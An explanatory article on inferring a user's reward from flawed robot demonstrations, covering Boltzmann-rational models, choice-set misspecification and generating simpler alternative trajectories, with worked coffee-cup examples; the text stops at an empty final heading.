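# Learning a user's objective from flawed demonstrations by comparing them with simpler and similar alternatives

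## What a flawed demonstration can and cannot reveal

In learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, a person shows a robot or other machine how to do a task instead of programming it. The person steers a robot arm, drives a car or plays a video game, and the machine learns from the recording. Most methods treat the recording as an example of good behaviour, which works when the person is good at the task. Often the person is not good at it, or cannot show their skill through the available controls. For these cases, a smaller group of methods tries to infer the person's goal and achieve it better than they did.

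In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) describe a person who uses a joystick to make a robot arm carry a cup of coffee upright. Keeping the cup level as it moves requires coordinating the arm's many joints at once. A practised operator could do this, but this user spills some coffee in every attempt. For their user study of the task, Jonnavittula and Losey gave participants a joystick with two degrees of freedom to drive an arm with seven, and they coupled the arm's motion across the table to its rotation, so that moving the cup tipped it. The user knows the goal, but the robot gets a handful of recordings, all with a tilted cup, and nothing in them marks the tilt as a mistake.

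### Trajectories, rewards and policies

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, from picking the cup up to putting it down. A state is where the arm and the cup are and at what angle, and an action is how the arm moves at a given moment. A demonstration is a trajectory that the user supplies to teach. A policy is a rule for acting that gives the probability of each possible action in each state.

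A feature is a measured property, such as the tilt of the cup, and a reward function turns features into a score. Jonnavittula and Losey use a weighted sum:

r(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, Φ(ξ) is the list of its features and θ is the list of weights. Someone who wants the coffee cup kept upright puts a large negative weight on tilt and perhaps a small negative one on time. Those weights define the true reward, which the robot never observes. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) instead scores each state and defines the trajectory's return as the sum of those scores, with later states counting slightly less. For the cup, each score would measure how level the coffee was at that moment.

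### Why copying keeps the spill

Behaviour cloning uses no reward. It treats each recorded state and the action the user took there as a training example, and fits a policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. If the user pushed the joystick sideways at a point where that tips the cup, the clone does the same, because the training objective doesn't include the coffee.

Cloning can remove errors that fall roughly at random. If a user drifts left about as often as right, a policy fitted to the average steers down the middle. Brown and colleagues therefore expect a clone to perform about as well as the demonstrator's average in such cases, and slightly better at best. The coffee user's mistakes aren't random, because the controls tip the cup on every crossing, so averaging would not remove them.

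Their results fit this expectation fairly well. On nine simulated tasks, the clone scored below the average of the demonstrations in six and above it in three. In the video game Breakout it scored 29.75 against an average of 34.5, in Enduro 83.4 against 85.5, and in Seaquest 530 against 524. The clearest exception is Q\*bert, where the clone scored about 1,014 against an average of 770 and a best demonstration of 850, but with a standard deviation of 721. These scores are the best of three random seeds, so if anything they overstate how well the clones typically do.

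### Why inferring a goal can keep it too

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, and a second algorithm then searches for a policy with a high return under that reward. If the inferred reward penalises tilt, the robot could hold the cup straighter than the user did. However, standard IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstration is optimal or nearly so, and a reward under which spilling the cup is optimal is not the one the user had in mind.

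*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward, but is guaranteed to produce a policy that performs close to the expert as measured by that unknown reward. This guarantee is valuable when the expert is a skilled driver, but with the coffee user as the expert, it means only that the robot will do about as well as someone who spills.

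Later methods allow for slips. The usual tool is the Boltzmann-rational model, which gives the probability that a person shows trajectory ξ:

P(ξ) = exp(β · r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ′))

The sum is over all trajectories ξ′ that the learner assumes the person could have shown. At β = 0 the person picks among them at random, and at large β the person almost always picks the best one. So a spilled cup is still evidence that the user wanted a spill, but it no longer proves it.

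For example, suppose there are five ways to carry the cup, which spill none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the coffee, and the user's best effort to keep the cup upright spills three quarters. The learner compares two possible rewards: minus the fraction spilled (the user wants the cup upright) and plus the fraction spilled (the user wants it emptied). With β = 5, someone who wanted the cup upright would spill three quarters about 1.7% of the time, and someone who wanted it emptied would do so about 20% of the time. If the learner started at even odds, the odds are now 12 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal. After two more such demonstrations, they are about 1,800 to 1.

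More demonstrations make the inference worse, because the model treats each slip as an independent random error, while the user's limits stay the same. Tuning β doesn't help. As Jonnavittula and Losey point out for a case like this one, any β above zero favours the spill, and a lower value only makes the inference worsen more slowly.

The model is also an odd description of people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which infers rewards from someone who is still learning the task, notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every option. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think that no simple model of how wants turn into behaviour will ever be fully right. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the person led to large errors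 in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model led to smaller ones. This suggests learning both the reward and the user's particular way of erring from the same recordings.

### Why watching cannot separate wants from errors

Even a flawless demonstrator leaves the reward open. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this degeneracy: for any observed policy, a large set of reward functions makes it optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. A less trivial case adds a bonus for arriving in a state and takes the same amount away on leaving it:

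r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state, γ the discount on later rewards, h any function of the state, and E the expected value. Over a whole trajectory, the bonuses and charges cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting point, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, without prior restrictions on the reward, behaviour can only identify a set of rewards related in this way.

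Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward or rescaling it changes nothing of interest, and that observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments can resolve the rest. But their own result concerns people who make mistakes, and in that case more observation may not help.

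They grant the learner more than any robot will have: complete knowledge of what the person does in every state. They then describe the person as a pair, made up of a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, bias and clumsiness. A pair fits if its planner, given its reward, produces the observed policy. The coffee user's policy fits at least these:

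| What the user wants | How the user turns wants into joystick movements |
|---|---|
| The cup upright | Steers as well as limited skill allows |
| The cup tipped | Steers as that same user would if the goal were the opposite |
| Nothing | Makes these movements whatever the goal |
| To make exactly these movements | Always picks the best action |
| To avoid exactly these movements | Always picks the worst action |

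All five predict every movement equally well. Any reward fits the observed policy, since one can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. This ambiguity can lead to high regret, which is the true reward of the best available behaviour minus that of the behaviour the learner chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever policy the learner adopts, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible. Without an assumption about the planner, the learner cannot rule that reward out.

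A natural way to choose among the pairs that fit is to prefer the simplest, as scientists prefer the simpler theory. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair (its Kolmogorov complexity).

1. Running a pair's planner on its reward produces the policy. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The last three pairs in the table consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, such as "score 1 for doing this and 0 otherwise". They therefore sit close to the minimum.
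3. Putting a minus sign on the reward and another on the planner turns "wants the cup upright" into "wants the cup tipped". Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so simplicity barely distinguishes a goal from its opposite.

One could design a programming language in which the steps fail, but they appear sound in any ordinary language because each operation takes only a line or two of code.

 

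Put more plainly, the steps hold in any ordinary language, because each operation they rely on is short.

A poker example in the same paper makes the pair with two minus signs look less like a trick. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely. Or she may be fond of Bob, want him to win big, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. The two goals are exact opposites, but each makes calling sensible given the belief that goes with it.

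Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, since it must specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. This argument is weaker, and they label it a conjecture. A person's wants and limits could be very intricate and still be the shortest way to generate their behavior. But the result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture, and in the coffee cup example the only question is the sign of the reward.

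### The added assumption

Any method therefore has to add something that the recordings don't contain. The Boltzmann-rational model adds the assumption that errors are noise around what the person wants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead adds an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best, and keeps every reward under which the behaviour stays within that bound. Someone has to supply the bound, and a generous one would keep "wants the cup upright" along with many other candidate rewards.

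Jonnavittula and Losey, and Brown and colleagues, assume instead that the demonstration is better, by the user's own standards, than certain alternatives that a program can generate from it. Other methods for outperforming a flawed teacher require the user to rank attempts, correct the robot or label failures, but this one needs only the demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey express the assumption through the choice set, meaning the trajectories this particular user is able to show. Brown and colleagues generate alternatives by adding increasing amounts of noise to a cloned policy.

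For the coffee cup, the assumption determines the sign of the reward for spilling. A shakier version of the same carry would spill more. If the user wanted the coffee spilled, that version would be better, which the assumption rules out. The assumption also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, under which no trajectory is better than any other. But comparing the carry with shakier versions cannot by itself distinguish a user who wanted to spill nothing from one who wanted to pour out a little coffee slowly, since either user's carry would be better than its shakier versions.

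## Reading a demonstration against what the user could have done instead

Spilling three quarters of the coffee while carrying a cup is a bad result for a practised operator, but it may be the best possible result for someone who usually spills all of it. To interpret the demonstration, the robot needs some idea of what else this user could have done.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) turned this idea into a general formalism. It treats every kind of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, called the choice set. A grounding function translates each option into robot behaviour that a reward function can score. For instance, a person can switch a robot off or leave it running. Switching it off translates into the motion so far followed by standing still, and leaving it running translates into the completed motion. If the person switches it off, the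 robot can infer that they would rather have it stand still than finish.

A demonstration is already a trajectory, so it needs no translation, but the robot never observes the choice set the user picked it from. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may assume the wrong choice set and infer a worse reward as a result. According to Jonnavittula and Losey, IRL methods traditionally assume that the user could have shown anything the robot can physically do. For the coffee user, that includes many trajectories that would keep the coffee level but that the user cannot produce.

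### How the choice set enters the learning rule

Jonnavittula and Losey start from Bayes' rule. Before seeing anything, the robot gives each candidate reward r a prior probability P(r). If the N demonstrations ξ₁, …, ξ_N are independent once the reward is known, their likelihoods multiply:

b(r) ∝ P(r) · P(ξ₁ | r, Ξ_R) · … · P(ξ_N | r, Ξ_R)

Here b(r) is the robot's belief in r after the demonstrations, and Ξ_R is its estimate of the user's choice set. Each likelihood comes from the Boltzmann-rational model, with the sum in its denominator running over Ξ_R. That sum is the same for every demonstration, so the product simplifies to the learning rule:

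b(r) ∝ P(r) · exp(β · [r(ξ₁) + … + r(ξ_N)]) / [Σ exp(β · r(ξ′))]^N

The numerator is large for any reward that scores the demonstrations highly, even one that scores everything highly. The denominator corrects for this, so a candidate gains only if it scores the demonstrations well compared with the other members of Ξ_R. Adding a perfectly level carry to Ξ_R therefore counts heavily against "keep the cup upright", which scores that carry far above the demonstration.

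### One carry, two choice sets

The following numbers are an illustration. Let the score of a carry be the fraction of coffee left in the cup, and let the user's demonstration keep 0.25. "Keep upright" has a reward equal to the score, "spill" has a reward equal to minus the score, and the robot starts with even odds between them. With β = 5, each possible carry contributes these terms:

| Fraction kept | Term under "keep upright" | Term under "spill" |
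|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.607 |
| 0.25 (the demonstration) | 3.49 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 12.18 | 0.082 |
| 0.75 | 42.52 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 148.41 | 0.007 |

With the five carries of the earlier example (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), the demonstration has a likelihood of 3.49 / 207.6 = 0.017 under "keep upright" and 0.287 / 1.399 = 0.205 under "spill". The odds are again 12 to 1 in favor of "spill", so the belief in "keep upright" is 0.017 / (0.017 + 0.205), or about 8%.

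Now suppose the robot assumes the user could only have kept 0, 0.1 or 0.25. The likelihoods become 3.49 / 6.14 = 0.569 and 0.287 / 1.893 = 0.151, and the belief in "keep upright" rises to about 79%. The recording, the prior and β are unchanged. Three such demonstrations raise the belief to about 98%, whereas with the full range of carries, each repetition made the robot more confident in the wrong goal.

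The arithmetic also shows why no positive β rescues the full-range case. The five carries are symmetric around one half, so the sum under "keep upright" is always exp(β) times the sum under "spill". The demonstration's own terms differ by a factor of only exp(β/2). The odds in favour of "keep upright" are therefore

exp(β/2) / exp(β) = exp(−β/2)

This is below 1 for every positive β. At β = 0 it equals 1, but then the robot learns nothing from any demonstration. When 0.25 is the most the user could have kept, the demonstration has the largest term in the set under "keep upright" and the smallest under "spill", so every positive β favours "keep upright" instead.

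### Estimating the user's skill instead

A robot can also deal with a clumsy user by estimating how clumsy they are. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) have the robot infer the reward and the noise level together, updating a joint belief after each demonstration. (They write the noise level as a temperature, so their β is small for experts.) Their simulated people steered a mobile robot across five maps with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid.

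A learner that assumed the wrong level of skill had about 100 times the regret of one that inferred it. That factor probably overstates the benefit of inferring skill, since Carreno-Medrano and colleagues deliberately took the wrong level from a different skill group. The simulated people also erred in the way the learner's model assumed. Regret was about six times larger when the candidates the learner considered did not include the true person.

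For the coffee user, estimating β wouldn't help. With the full range of five carries, "keep upright" explains the demonstration best when β is zero, meaning that the user picks at random and shows this carry 20% of the time. "Spill" explains it best when β is roughly 2.3, which gives this carry a probability of about 26%. So the most likely account is still that the user wants to spill and is moderately good at it. Ten such demonstrations would favor that account over random choice by about 14 to 1.

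A single noise level can't describe someone who errs in the same direction every time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) introduces IRLEED, a method that also models each person's consistent bias. Demonstrator i acts as if the reward were r + ε_i, where ε_i is their bias, and each person's β_i sets how noisy their choices are. The algorithm fits one shared r to everyone, and people with a higher β_i have more influence on it.

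Across 121 combinations of noise and bias in a simulated grid, IRLEED improved on standard maximum-entropy IRL by an average of 30.3%. It helped most when the demonstrators were precise but biased, much like the coffee user. When IRLEED learned from noisy and biased demonstrators in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, its policy achieved 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return. The IRL method it extends achieved 0.68 times that return.

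But IRLEED relies on several demonstrators with different biases. With only one, the recordings depend only on the sum r + ε, and any way of splitting the sum fits equally well. In the grid experiment, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the biases from a distribution centred on zero, so they tended to cancel across people. A joystick that tips the cup for everybody would give everybody a similar bias, and the method could easily mistake that bias for part of the shared reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that other rewards can fit as well as the true one, and they don't guarantee that the method will recover the true one.

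*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) avoids the estimation by assuming a known bound on each weaker demonstrator's shortfall, but it also requires demonstrations from an optimal expert. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) is closer to the choice-set approach. It considers demonstrations that look suboptimal because the person and the robot have wrong models of each other's capabilities. In the coffee example, the robot wrongly believes that the user could have carried the coffee without tilting it.

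### Is it safer to overestimate or underestimate?

The robot will rarely get the user's choice set exactly right, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask which error does less damage. The robot overestimates the user if its estimate Ξ_R contains the whole real set plus other trajectories, and underestimates the user if Ξ_R contains only part of the real set. For the proofs, they assume that a perfectly rational user (β → ∞) always shows the best trajectory in the real set, that Ξ_R includes this demonstration, and that no two trajectories earn the same reward.

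The likelihood of a demonstration is then 1 if it is the best trajectory in Ξ_R under the candidate reward and 0 otherwise, so each demonstration rules out the candidates under which it is not the best.

According to Proposition 1, a robot that overestimates the user should be at least as confident as one that knows the real choice set, and a robot that underestimates the user should be at most as confident. This is because the larger Ξ_R is, the more trajectories the demonstration has to outperform, and the fewer candidates remain. Jonnavittula and Losey call these robots risk-seeking and risk-averse, respectively. They measure confidence by Shannon entropy, which is zero when one candidate has all the probability and one bit when two candidates are equally likely.

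Proposition 2 describes the worst case of overestimating the user's options. If Ξ_R contains a level carry that the user can't produce, the demonstration is no longer the best option under "keep upright", and the true reward drops to probability zero. If the demonstration is best under some other reward, that reward can end up with probability one. Further demonstrations can't correct the error, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

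The worst case is milder when the robot underestimates what the user could have done. By Proposition 3, it occurs when Ξ_R contains only the demonstration. The demonstration is then the best option under every reward, so the robot's belief stays at its prior.

Underestimating the choice set is safe here because the best trajectory in the real set is also the best in any subset that includes it. No demonstration therefore rules out the true reward, and its probability never falls below its prior.

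### Where the proofs stop holding

The step in Proposition 1 from "fewer rewards survive" to "lower entropy" needs a uniform prior, which the proof doesn't mention. For example, three candidate rewards with priors of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of about 0.57 bits. If an extra alternative in Ξ_R rules out the most likely one, the other two are left at 0.5 each and the entropy rises to 1 bit, so the robot is less sure which reward is right.

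The assumption of perfect rationality also matters. With β = 5 and even priors again, imagine a user who can either empty the cup or keep a quarter of its contents. A robot that knows this gives "keep upright" a probability of 78% after seeing the user keep a quarter, with an entropy of 0.77 bits. If the robot wrongly believes the user could also have kept half, the demonstration lies exactly midway between the two alternatives. Both goals then explain it equally well, and the entropy rises to 1 bit. Overestimating what the user could do has therefore made the robot more cautious.

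Whether the conclusion of Proposition 2 holds here also depends on how one takes the limit in β. With the full range of carries, keeping a quarter is not the best option under "spill" either, because the user could have emptied the cup. If β is set to infinity, both rewards therefore get a likelihood of zero, so Bayes' rule would divide by zero. If β grows without bound, the odds exp(−β/2) approach zero and the robot becomes certain of "spill", so the conclusion holds.

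Underestimating the user's options can also make the robot less confident in the true objective if the user sometimes slips. Suppose the user can keep 0, 0.1 or 0.25 and wants the cup upright. At β = 5, they keep 0.1 about 27% of the time. If the robot sees that attempt and its Ξ_R contains only 0.1 and 0.25, its belief in "keep upright" falls from 50% to 32%. Proposition 3 rules this out only because it assumes the user never slips.

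The most important assumption in practice is probably that a small Ξ_R lies wholly inside the user's real choice set. A program that generates alternatives can include some that the user couldn't have shown and leave out others that they could have. The proofs don't cover the resulting set, even if it is small.

Jonnavittula and Losey drop the assumption of perfect rationality in their simulations. Their simulated users steered around lava with limited vision, balanced a pole, landed a craft, and guided three cars while controlling one at a time. Across these tasks and a range of β values, the learner that assumed users could give any demonstration was overconfident, and the learners that underestimated what users could demonstrate were overcautious. Proposition 1 predicts this, so the counterexamples above don't seem typical of these tasks.

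### An experiment with deliberately wrong choice sets

The results in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) are harder to reconcile with Proposition 1. The experiments used four 20-by-20 grids with lava in some squares and a goal in one corner. A simulated person chose the best path from their choice set, and a robot that assumed a different set inferred how much the person cared about lava and time. Both sets were random selections from the paths that are optimal under at least one reward.

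Freedman and colleagues sorted the errors by how the two sets overlapped and by whether the person could choose the best path across both sets. They ran 24 trials of each type, six in each grid. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the person's real choice set, so regret is negative when assuming the wrong set happens to help.

| Robot's choice set | Who has the best path | Robot's confidence | Mean regret |
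|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the person's | Both | Too high | 0.04 |
| Contains the person's | Both | Too low | −0.04 |
| Partly overlaps | Both | Too high | −0.001 |
| Contains the person's | Robot only | Too low | 0.228 |
| Partly overlaps | Robot only | Mixed | 2.059 |

The experiment's results on confidence contradict Proposition 1. Robots whose set was too small had on average 0.256 less entropy than they should have had, and robots whose set was too large and included the best path for both had 0.256 more. Freedman and colleagues show that these differences are equal and opposite because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns one kind of error into the other without changing the person's choice. This symmetry doesn't explain why the robots with the smaller set are the overconfident ones.

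One difference from the proofs is that the robot used the Boltzmann rule, under which a larger set can lower confidence, as the half-full carry did above. But Jonnavittula and Losey also used that rule in their simulations and found the opposite, so the effect on confidence seems to depend on the task and how the sets arise.

The two papers agree more about the damage done than their advice suggests. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set for the robot, while Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one. But the coffee user belongs in the fourth row of the table, where the robot's set contains everything the user can do plus a level carry that they can't, and mean regret is 0.228. If the robot's set instead lies inside the user's, the user must have access to the best option in either set. That case is the first row, where mean regret is only 0.04, which favours underestimating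 what the user can do.

This support is weak, though. With 24 trials and standard deviations of 0.64 and 0.49, the difference between the two rows is only slightly larger than its standard error. The median regret was zero for every type of error, so most wrong sets didn't change what the robot did.

Freedman and colleagues favour large sets partly because these make the error in the last row less likely. That error's mean regret of 2.059 comes largely from a few disasters, the worst with a regret of 24.7. They happen when the demonstration is the worst option in the robot's set, so the robot infers the opposite of what the user wants. In the coffee example, removing the emptied cup from the full range leaves 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the robot's belief in "keep upright" falls from 8% to about 2%. A small set is safer only if it leaves out what the user couldn't do and keeps some things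 they could have done that are worse than the demonstration.

Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic error in a fifth grid. The person considered only paths that end at the goal, and therefore showed a long one that crossed lava. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This one extra path was enough to cause a regret of 0.666, though the robot was less confident than it should have been, with entropy 0.614 too high.

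### Why not wait for the user to show the whole set?

The robot could avoid guessing by including only the user's demonstrations in Ξ_R. Every member is then certain to be within the user's abilities. But people try to show their best when teaching, and the comparison also needs their worse attempts.

Proposition 4 puts a number on this. Jonnavittula and Losey scale the rewards so that the worst trajectory in the user's real choice set scores 0 and the best scores 1. The worst one is most likely to appear if a single trajectory scores 1 and all the others score 0. In that case, with K trajectories in the set, its probability in any one demonstration is 1 / (K − 1 + exp(β)). The chance that it appears at least once in N demonstrations is therefore at most

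1 − [1 − 1 / (K − 1 + exp(β))]^N

Suppose the coffee user can only tilt the cup or flip it over, so that K = 2, and let β = 5. The chance of a flip is 1 in 149 per demonstration, and the chance of at least one flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. It would take about 104 demonstrations to reach an even chance. In Jonnavittula and Losey's user study, people gave three to five demonstrations per task.

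The result depends heavily on β. With β = 1, the flip has a 27% chance of appearing in each demonstration and a 96% chance of appearing at least once in ten. Waiting for the flip takes many demonstrations mainly when users reliably do their best, and the Boltzmann-rational model also allows for the least error from these users.

Economists have the same problem when they infer preferences from purchases without knowing which products a shopper considered. Their standard logit model has the same form as the Boltzmann-rational one. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) explain in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* that wrongly adding products to a shopper's choice set gives wrong estimates even with unlimited data, while using a subset of the real set can give correct ones. This independently supports underestimating the choice set rather than overestimating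 it. They suggest building the subset from the shopper's own past purchases. This works better for a shopper who buys various things than for a teacher who keeps repeating their best attempt.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, recover the choice sets and the preferences together. Their method requires either a long record of choices or a fairly small number of possible choice sets. A robot with only a handful of joystick recordings would therefore have to narrow down the possible sets in advance.

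There is also a catch in using subsets, which matters for any robot that builds its alternatives from the demonstration. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, points out that a subset generally gives correct estimates only after a correction for how the analyst drew it. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, accept that their original estimator was wrong and change their definition of a suitable subset. The corrected likelihood of choosing option i from the subset D, written with β and r as above, is

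P(i | D) = π(D | i) · exp(β · r(i)) / Σ π(D | j) · exp(β · r(j))

Here π(D | j) is the probability that the analyst would have ended up with D if the person had chosen j. If the analyst adds a fixed number of other options uniformly at random, this probability is the same for every j and cancels.

The correction factor doesn't cancel if the robot generates only alternatives that are worse than the user's carry. Suppose the user's carry keeps 0.25 and the robot generates alternatives that keep 0.1 and 0. If the user had shown the carry that keeps 0.1, the robot could not have generated the one that keeps 0.25, so the correction factor for 0.1 is zero. The factor for 0 is zero for the same reason. Only the demonstration's own term is left, so its likelihood is 1 under both goals and the belief in "keep upright" stays at 50%. The 79% in the coffee example is justified only if 0, 0.1 and 0.25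 are the carries this user could have shown.

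## Generating similar and simpler alternatives

A program that generates alternatives has to use a few attempts by the user to propose other trajectories that the same user could have shown. Jonnavittula and Losey treat those attempts as the limit of the user's abilities and assume that the user could also have managed anything similar or simpler. For example, someone who carried a cup across the table with some care could presumably also have carried it less carefully.

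The paper proposes three ways to generate similar but simpler trajectories: adding noise to the motion, leaving out some of the user's inputs, or holding the inputs steadier. It offers these as a starting point.

### Adding noise

People make small slips when they steer a robot, such as pushing the joystick up when they meant to push it right. To imitate these slips, the program draws a random disturbance σ and adds it to the demonstration:

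ξ′ = ξ + Aσ

Here σ holds one random number per time step, and the matrix A determines how far each number's effect spreads along the trajectory. If each number moved only its own time step, the path would be jagged, unlike one a person would steer.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, give a matrix that avoids this. They start from a matrix D that computes the acceleration along a path, and then use A = (DᵀD)⁻¹, which favours deformations with little acceleration. For a path of three points, this works out as

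| | Disturb point 1 | Disturb point 2 | Disturb point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of point 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Shift of point 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Shift of point 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A disturbance of 1 at the middle point shifts the three points by 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4, so the path gets a smooth bump instead of a spike. Mehta and Losey draw the disturbances from a zero-mean Gaussian distribution, so a bump is equally likely to go in either direction.

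That symmetry causes a problem for users like the one with the coffee. Suppose the user's carry tilts the cup by 0.4 and only tilt matters. A disturbance of 0.1 produces a tilt of 0.5 in one direction and 0.3 in the other. If the program adds both alternatives, the demonstration lies exactly midway between them, so "keep upright" and "spill" explain it equally well at any β. Both directions increase the tilt only when the disturbance exceeds 0.8, because one of them then tips the cup past level to more than 0.4 on the other side.

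Noise works better when the demonstration is already close to what the user wants. If the cup is nearly level, almost any disturbance tilts it more. But if the user's errors all go the same way, the demonstration is some distance from the best way to carry the cup, and small changes to it are about as likely to help as to hurt.

### Leaving inputs out

Let u be a single joystick input, U the whole sequence of inputs, and g(U) the trajectory that results when the robot executes them. The sparse alternative is ξ′ = g(U\*), with

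U\* = arg min ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ · ‖U‖₁²

The first term is the squared distance from the demonstration. In the second, ‖U‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the inputs, and λ is its weight. This penalty tends to set small inputs to exactly zero, whereas a penalty on the sum of squares would shrink all the inputs a little.

The rationale is that every input takes effort and attention, so a less attentive user would have left some out. The coffee user would be most likely to leave out the small rotation that corrects the tilt. The alternative then tilts more than the demonstration did, and comparing the two shows that the user's extra effort went into reducing the tilt. Adding noise to the demonstration wouldn't selectively remove such corrections.

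Whether it works depends on λ. As an illustration, take a carry with one step. The user moves the cup by 1.0 and rotates it by 0.2 to correct it. The tilt is 0.6 times the movement minus the rotation, so the demonstration tilts the cup by 0.4. Call the alternative's movement m and its rotation q. The program minimises

(1 − m)² + (0.2 − q)² + λ · (|m| + |q|)²

From λ = 0.25 upwards, the best choice is no rotation at all and a movement of 1 / (1 + λ). Some solutions are:

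| Penalty weight λ | Movement | Rotation | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the demonstration) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |

With a weight of 0.25, the alternative tilts the cup more than the user did, as intended. With a weight of 1, it tilts the cup less, because the program cuts both the movement that causes the tilt and the rotation that corrects it. Suppose the robot scores carries by tilt alone, has β = 5 and initially assigns "keep upright" a probability of 50%. Comparing the user's recording with the alternative at weight 0.25 raises that probability to 60%, while comparing the same recording with the alternative at weight 1 lowers it to 38%.

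Adding distance to the reward reduces the mistake but doesn't remove it. At weight 1, the cup covers only half the distance, so the robot could conclude that the user accepted a bit more tilt to get the cup to its destination, which is still evidence against the user caring a lot about tilt. At weight 0.25, the alternative is worse on both tilt and distance, so caring only about distance would also explain the demonstration.

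In this example, any weight between 0 and 0.5 gives an alternative that is worse than the demonstration. But the cutoff depends on how strongly movement tips the cup and how large the user's correction was, so it would differ for another robot or user. The robot can't check whether its alternatives are worse than the demonstration, because that requires the reward it is trying to learn. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge the limitation that their generators need hyperparameter tuning, which may depend on the environment.

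### Holding the inputs steady

Precise control of an arm often requires the user to keep changing what they do. They adjust the cup's position, rotate it upright, then fix the position again. Holding the joystick still is easier, so Jonnavittula and Losey also generate trajectories that penalise changes between one input and the next:

U\* = arg min ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ · Σ ‖uᵗ − uᵗ⁻¹‖²

Here uᵗ is the input at time t. This alternative can use as much total input as the demonstration but spreads it more evenly. A quick rotation halfway across the table becomes a slow one over the whole path, which doesn't match the moments when the cup tips.

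Many of the input changes made by a user with a hand tremor are not useful, but this generator assumes that they are. This is troubling because Jonnavittula and Losey designed the method with disabled and elderly users in mind. Suppose the user is trying to hold a level cup in place, but their hand jerks it by 0.3 in one time step and back again in the next. The tilts after the two steps are 0.3 and 0, an average of 0.15. With a very large λ, the program picks a constant rotation of 0.06 per step, which gives tilts of 0.06 and 0.12, an average of 0.09. The steadier motion is better, so treating the user's motion as the better one would count against "keep upright".

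### From the alternatives to a belief

Algorithm 1 in their paper combines the generators with the learning rule from the previous section:

1. Collect the user's demonstrations ξ₁, …, ξ_N.
2. Start the estimated choice set Ξ_R with these demonstrations.
3. Go through the demonstrations. For each of them, generate an alternative with more noise, sparser inputs or more consistent inputs, and add it to Ξ_R.
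4. Apply the learning rule with this Ξ_R to get the belief in each candidate reward.

For example, suppose the user demonstrates two carries, which keep 0.25 and 0.2 of the coffee, and the program generates one alternative from each, which keep 0.1 and 0.05. With β = 5 and even odds at the start, the sum over Ξ_R is 9.14 under "keep upright" and 2.04 under "spill", and the numerators are 9.49 and 0.105. Each numerator is divided by the square of its sum, because there are two demonstrations. This gives likelihoods of 0.114 and 0.025, so the belief in "keep upright" is 82%.

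Each demonstration also serves as an alternative to the others here. The carry that keeps 0.2 counts as something the user could have done instead of the one that keeps 0.25, and vice versa, which is reasonable because the user has managed both.

But Algorithm 1 doesn't include the correction that Guevara called for, so the 82% is right only to the extent that the four carries fairly represent what this user could have shown.

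### Near-copies

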